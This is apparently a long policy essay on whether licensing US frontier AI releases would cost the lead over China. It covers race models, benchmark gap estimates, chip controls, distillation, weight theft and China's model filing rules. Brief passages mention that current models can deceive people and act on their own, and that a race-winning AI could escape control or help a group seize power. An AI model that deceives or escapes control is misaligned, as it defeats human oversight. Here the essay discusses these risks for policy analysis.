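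A rival can steal a model before its release. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people generally put the security of AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, whose top level means being able to resist a determined attack by a powerful state. If licensing kept a finished model in a poorly secured laboratory for an extra month, spies would have another month to steal it before the public could use it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. A licence with strict security conditions could therefore save more of the lead than the review used up.

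Parrack also doubts that a slower pace would add much time overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. More careful development might be as fast as rushing if it avoided such setbacks. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from one company in one year, and a licence would save time only if its tests caught problems that the company would otherwise have missed.

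### Would the rival keep going?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that the two countries were in a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

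There is also evidence that China is racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The objection to licensing could apply even if China is not racing, because Chinese companies only have to keep improving their models for ordinary commercial reasons while American ones wait. An American licence would not hold the Chinese companies back, though China's own release rules may do so somewhat.

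The rival's speed may still depend on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing convinces other countries that they must race too, and that restraint makes them less likely to do so. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this interaction.

### How competition wears down safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

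A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own victory more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

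*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Greater enmity between teams lowers safety because losing to a rival is worse. Adding more teams also lowers safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes its victory worth about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to cut its safety that far as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* at Δ/*e*.

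The following chances of disaster come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 2, so teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
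| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities usually raises the danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows that taking precautions could make it lose the race. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that took few risks.

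In this model, a licence would set a minimum level of safety for every team under one government, which would remove the competitive pressure between American companies. That pressure may be strong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

The foreign rival still limits how strict the licence can be. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to 0.6 without losing its lead. A licence requiring 0.9 would give the rival a reason to cut corners and overtake. The rules can be stricter if the lead grows or enmity falls.

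Among other simplifications, the model has teams choose their safety only once, so they cannot watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader will at some point pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

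In this model, restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information may therefore not apply where competitors can react to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a licence requiring developers to report on their internal models would help American companies trust each other, but would reassure China only if China could see some of the information.

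Both models assume that players calculate well. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development, but the data did not support the predicted difference between levels of risk. Governments may not behave like people in a laboratory, but the result suggests that a country that lost its lead because of its licensing rules might soon drop them.

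### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In the pessimistic view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, instead treats the race as a trust dilemma, often called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if not.

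The table gives one country's payoff in each game. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and those for the stag hunt from *The Manhattan Trap*.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This country races, the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| This country holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing however much it trusts its rival, but in the stag hunt it does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the rival will too. At exactly one in nine, both choices have an average payoff of 10/9.

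That low threshold depends on the assumption that racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* defends this assumption by arguing that an AI powerful enough to win the race could also start a war, escape control or help a small group seize power at home. If the lone racer got 9.5 instead of 2, the country would need to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. Someone who thinks the winner would probably keep control and profit enormously will put that payoff above 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

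Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make smaller changes to their own numbers. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the shared dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better whenever the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Their case for restraint therefore depends mostly on their claim that diplomacy and deterrence can change what the rival does.

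Roussel and colleagues model how the size of the lead affects two states' choices to pause or race towards superintelligence. In their model, a winner that has raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both states. Suppose that the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low. The formulas then imply that each state will pause if the other does, provided that a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the other state races, pausing makes sense only if that ratio is at least 8.9.

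If one state's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will pause even against a racing rival once the catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. But the state that is behind will race against a pausing leader unless the catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad. If both states consider the catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the follower races.

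A licence requires much less than a pause, so these thresholds probably overstate the difficulty, but the pattern still matters for designing a licensing law. A leader can hold back most easily when it is far ahead, though the follower may not stop in response. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level, and a fixed wait for every generation of models would eventually bring them to that point.

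### What is a lead worth?

The objection depends most on the claim that losing the lead would bring grave harm. Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, accepts this claim. He wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes two reasons from his September essay. The first is that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to avoid. The second is that, even if nothing went wrong, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

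Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts, without demonstrating, that a better model leads to military domination. A country needs minerals, factories, energy, trained soldiers and supply lines to turn a model into a fleet of drones. One country might lead in solving mathematical problems while the other leads in robotics or in using AI in its factories. In Bauschard's view, a lead matters when it gives one side a specific ability that the other cannot counter, such as launching a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from.

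Cyberattacks are probably the best example for Amodei's side, because software can spread without new factories. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest test suggests that an ability can go from useless to reliable in one generation. But dominating a country would take far more than breaking into an undefended network.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one that has only today's models, but not one that is a single step behind. If AI develops through 30 levels of capability, level 30 might beat level 15 without giving much advantage over level 29. A six-month lead would then be decisive only if six months of progress covered many levels. Amodei thinks that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, largely because it now helps to build its successors. If that continues, each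 month of lead will give a country a larger advantage, and it will lose more with each month of delay.

Nuclear weapons make domination harder still. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. They add that fear of these methods might be enough to make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

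A large lead can be dangerous for the country that has it. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, the lead will not last if rivals can steal the technology, and if they can't, they may attack the data centres before the leader finishes. Bauschard warns that China might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting against Taiwan while it still could. Rendall and colleagues think that a nuclear power would hesitate to start a war over research that looks harmless, but would hesitate less if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

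Even where a lead has military value, delaying a model's public release does not have to reduce that value, because armed forces can use the model before the public does. A licensing law could explicitly allow this. Governments already deal with developers outside the public market. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. Those reports do not establish that the agency had unreleased models, but a licence limited to general release would not stop it from using them.

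If developers had to wait for a license before using each model to help build the next, the army's future models would be delayed too. Legislators could exempt military research, but then the rule might not cover the most dangerous work.

A country can also prepare in case it loses its lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to build the capacity to withstand and counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, instead of relying on winning the race or slowing it. The better a country can do that, the less it loses by falling a few months behind.

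### Spending the lead on safety

A country with a lead can also spend time on testing and research without falling behind, but only if it is willing to give up some of that lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers could use more time to study current models, which can deceive people and act on their own, and so learn how to build the next ones safely. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to do either and researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

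By Bauschard's account, Amodei also thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If the lead is six months, slowing down by a year or two would also require an agreement with China, measures that slow China down, or some other American advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei relies partly on measures to slow China down, and also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

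Parrack thinks the extra time could come from computing power, where he estimates the American advantage at about nine to one. If China used half of its computing power for research, the United States could match that amount and have 17 times as much left over as China. It could use some of this for safety and security. But American computing power belongs to several competing companies, and none of them can decide how the whole country uses it.

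Suppose that the best American laboratory is one month ahead of the second, and that the best Chinese laboratory is five months behind that. The United States could slow down for six months before China caught up, but the leading laboratory could slow down for only one before an American competitor overtook it. Without a common rule, domestic competition will keep the laboratories from slowing down whether or not China is close. A licence that applied to every American laboratory would let them slow down together, so competition with China can be an argument for a licence as well as against one.

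### Comparing the two dangers

Losing a lead to China could be a disaster, but it counts against licensing only to the extent that licensing makes it more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how a government might think. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the superintelligence.

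A licence offers a third choice. Suppose it cuts the chance of losing control from 10% to 6% but creates some chance that China gets there first. If that chance is 2%, the total chance of a terrible outcome falls from 10% to about 8%, but if it is 10%, the total rises to about 15%. The licence is worth having only if the chance of China getting there first is less than about 4%.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, but the three delay cases suggest how they differ between licences. A one-month delay in public release would barely raise the chance that China takes the lead, since development continues and the armed forces can use the model anyway. Long waits between model generations could raise it a great deal if China kept its pace and did not depend on copying. Legislators could limit that danger by shortening the waits whenever China came closer, but officials would need a reliable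 measure of the lead.

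## How far ahead is the United States, and what keeps it there?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Officials who want to match a licence's waiting time to this lead would have to choose among estimates that differ by a factor of two. They would also need to know how much Chinese developers rely on copying released American models, because delaying the release of those models slows only the copying.

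### The measurements of 2026

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Those data run to about the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average gap of 4 months since January.

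In May CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind. Its method comes from the scoring of school exams. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the test results. On its ability scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

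The gap looked smaller in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

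Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures the gap in points instead of months. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models, from Moonshot and Xiaomi, six points behind GPT-5.5 in April. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By early December, the model was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

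| Estimate | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, July 2026, in Clark | Open-weight and closed, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
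| Artificial Analysis, April 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 6 points |
| Artificial Analysis' index in December 2026, in EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leaders | 11 to 12 points |

Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index, so the two point figures do not prove that the gap doubled. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, and its successor, Kimi K3, scored 57 in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) described this as a gain of 13 points, so Kimi K2.6 must have dropped to 44 on the revised scale.

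### Why the estimates differ

Developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI found a gap of eight months. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of the tests used non-public questions that developers could not have trained on.

In one of the two, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, the same two models scored 75% and 81%. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

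Leaked questions probably explain some of this, but many public tests have also become too easy. GLM-5.2 scored 99% on one mathematics exam and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so that exam can hardly separate them. The same problem may affect estimates that express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a story in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that it was about 3% by October. A gap of a few per cent could mean a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the tests are.

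Long, difficult tasks tend to show a wider gap than short ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible parts of websites when it was released in July. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked each model to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

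The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that in April Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind if one success is enough, but further behind if an attacker needs reliable success.

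Even the best-known indexes can disagree about the order of two models. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). GPT-6 Astra was then first on Epoch's index, and remained so until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two indexes use different tests and weight them differently.

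Comparisons of open with closed models are only a rough guide to the gap between countries. The best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, and those could be more capable than the open ones. All the estimates also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, so the American lead in finished models is probably longer than the table suggests, though nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how capable their unreleased models are.

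The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each one matches American models from four months earlier. The gap is four months on the day of a release but grows to about ten months by the day before the next one. Estimates published just after a big Chinese launch, as many were in July, will tend to show a small gap.

For someone planning an attack, the difference may be smaller than any of these figures. The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, but Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. Epoch's researchers later used GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a closed test, for about $1,000 each.

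### Chips

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers.

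Smuggling is one of the two main ways Chinese companies get around the restrictions. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips, PBS News reported.

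Until recently, a Chinese laboratory could also legally rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet, so no chip entered China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

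Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not until 2027, according to EconoTimes. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

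If the developer in the example, whose new models match those from four months earlier, released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its largest gap would rise from 10 months to 16 and its average gap from 7 to 10. The country's gap would grow less than that if other Chinese developers released models in between. It is too early to know how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate the harm if it hopes for an exemption, though a company that needs investors also has reason to play it down.

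### Do chip controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls argue that slowing China gives the United States time to be careful. If the controls put China another three months behind, American regulators can spend three months on testing and the United States will still have the lead it had before. Amodei's plan for slowing down relies partly on this effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

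Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, disagrees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that the restrictions had given Chinese chipmakers the energy and government support to develop faster. On this view, the controls give Huawei and other Chinese firms a protected market, and the profits they earn there pay for better chips. The United States loses revenue and the influence that comes from supplying a rival with something it needs. David Sacks has made a similar case for selling China less advanced American chips. In December 2025 President Trump partly accepted this argument and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers.

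A shortage of chips also gives laboratories a reason to use them efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts wrote that American laboratories use plentiful chips to maximize performance, while Chinese laboratories try to use fewer resources. The methods Chinese laboratories invent because of the shortage would still help them if they later got more chips.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Controls reduce the supply of computing power immediately, but building a chip industry takes many years. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before 2022, so the controls sped up an effort already under way. Stewart reports research showing that China is still more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. The delay that controls cause therefore matters more if the most dangerous models are likely within a few years, but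 Huawei is a greater concern if the competition is likely to last for decades.

The argument about influence is stronger against the rule on remote access than against the limits on sales. A chip that Nvidia sells to a Chinese company stays in China, but an American ally can cut off access to a rented chip within hours. By blocking rentals early, the United States gets a longer lead now but loses the ability to threaten a cutoff in a crisis.

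### Distillation

Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers. Worked solutions and records of an agent finishing a task are especially valuable for this because they contain every step. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but in February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

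On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

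Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A rough calculation supports the second view. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. If each one produced 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Moonshot collected about 7 billion tokens. It trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many, so most of the model's general knowledge must have come from other data. But a few billion tokens of expert answers can matter a great deal at the end of training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or to work as an agent. Moonshot may also have copied from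 other companies' models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity supports the accusation. American developers block many of their models' answers about cyberattacks, so other developers can't copy those answers. A simpler explanation that also fits the evidence is that long tasks take a lot of computing power to learn. This may be why Chinese models do worse both in cybersecurity and on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 was also far behind even though no safeguard stops a model from translating an ordinary program.

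Distillation can start soon after a release. Anthropic said that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is direct evidence that one rival was waiting for American releases, though it doesn't show how much MiniMax gained from them.

### Theft of weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, including any that the developer's safeguards would have blocked. The thief also doesn't have to wait for a release, so theft could erase the American lead in unreleased models as well as the lead that benchmarks measure.

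Weights are also small enough to carry on an ordinary hard drive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each, a model of that size takes up 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a spy could copy it out of a data centre in under three days. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the same theft would take more than eight months, which would leave time to detect it. But a data centre that serves millions of customers has to send out far more than that, so this defence works best for models that only the developer uses.

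*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, describes 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. It also introduced the five-level scale for rating AI companies' security. An employee can do a lot of damage without stealing the weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms.

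A stolen model alone would not keep China level for long. Running it for millions of users takes a great many chips, which is another reason the controls matter. The weights also do not show how the developer trained them, so China would still have to develop the next generation itself or steal that too.

### Published research and better algorithms

Rivals can learn a lot without copying or stealing anything. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its weights and a description of its training. OpenAI's release had shown competitors that the approach worked, which is often the most expensive thing to find out. American laboratories now learn from Chinese ones too, because Chinese laboratories publish more of their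 methods and weights than the leading American ones do.

Better algorithms reduce the advantage of having more chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing power. China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States, based on Epoch's figures. If that were the only difference between the countries, China would reach each level of capability about 13 months after the United States.

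The measured gap is roughly half of that. Copying, rented or smuggled chips, or more efficient methods could account for the difference. American computing power is also split among several companies that each train their own models, so the largest American training run may be much less than seven times the size of the largest Chinese one. The data cannot separate these explanations, but they suggest that chips alone do not determine the lead.

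### What this means for a licence

The more China depends on copying, the less a delayed American release shrinks the lead, and Chinese developers clearly both copy and do their own research. The lead is four to eight months, so delaying releases by one month would shrink it by at most a month, or between an eighth and a quarter.

A delay protects the lead only if it keeps the model away from people who would distil it. A company that sells early access to thousands of business customers during the review gives distillers most of what they need. A limited release to vetted users would let defenders start work while making copying harder. The licensing authority could also require protections against distillation, such as checking customers' identities, looking for groups of accounts that send similar requests, or hiding the model's full reasoning. These measures would slow China before and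 after release, and could save the United States more time than it lost to the review. They would also make the model less convenient for honest customers.

Announcements can help rivals too. In April, Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, months before the public could use a model of that kind. Chinese laboratories could learn from the announcement alone that such abilities were within reach. A licensing authority that published detailed reasons for its decisions might reveal even more. Its files would hold test results, training records and perhaps model weights, so spies would have reason to target it as well as the laboratories. Poor security at the authority could reduce the country's lead more than any licensing delay.

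Refusing to license the release of an open-weight model protects the American lead directly. If an American company published the weights of the best model in the world, Chinese developers would have it the same day and could build on it. The lead would shrink to whatever American laboratories had not yet released.

The gap also limits how much safety the United States can gain by refusing to license a model. If open-weight Chinese models match the cyber abilities of closed American ones after four to seven months, a dangerous ability that the United States holds back may be free to download within a year, unless China holds it back as well. The delay helps only if defenders use it, for example by getting security fixes to users faster. In Epoch's Firefox test, GLM 5.3 worked out its attacks from fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received.

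## Does China let its own developers release models freely?

China does not let its developers release models freely, at least in products aimed at its own public. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to Chinese users has had to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, first. The premise that Chinese developers release models without waiting is therefore partly false. But the CAC mostly checks the political content of a model's output, and a Chinese laboratory can build a stronger model and use it internally without the CAC's approval.

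### Who has to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Hogue-Spears points out in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the Measures regulate the service and not the model, so research and internal tools fall outside them.

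CAC's first draft, in April 2023, would have made developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, an impossible standard. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how scholars objected in print and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly until the regulators softened the text. China's leaders had just seen from ChatGPT that their companies were behind, and the economy was weak. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing repeatedly relaxes its control over technology when it feels vulnerable and tightens it when it feels strong. If they are right, fear of falling behind has already weakened China's release rules, and Beijing may tighten them again as its companies catch up.

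Chinese companies may face three procedures, which are easy to confuse.

| Procedure | Who goes through it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing, since 2022 | Services whose algorithms can influence public opinion, including ones that only recommend videos or news | Forms and a self-assessment, originally due within ten working days after launch |
| Large-model filing, since 2023 | Generative AI services open to the Chinese public | Documents, and official tests of the model before launch |
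| Local registration | Apps that use a model someone else has already filed | Registration with a local CAC office; the app must display the model's name and its filing or launch number |

The large-model filing is the one that resembles a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepted 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for a total of 302, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, including 133 new filings in September and October, and another 955 apps had completed the local registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

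That is about two a day, whereas American developers were releasing frontier models at a rate of about 24 a year in the spring. The figures show that a government can put a very large number of AI products through a compulsory procedure without stopping the release of new ones. They don't prove that a regulator could examine frontier models that quickly, because most of the Chinese services are nowhere near the frontier.

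### What officials test

The best account of the procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It lists the documents that a company hands over: a report on its own safety tests, the terms of service, the rules its staff follow when labelling data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. The company also creates accounts so that the provincial CAC office can use the model before the public does.

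Officials, or outside agencies working for them, then question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they question it again, until they are satisfied. The lawyers contradicted each other on some points, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the papers to Beijing. CAC doesn't publish its questions, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the content of the answers mattered most.

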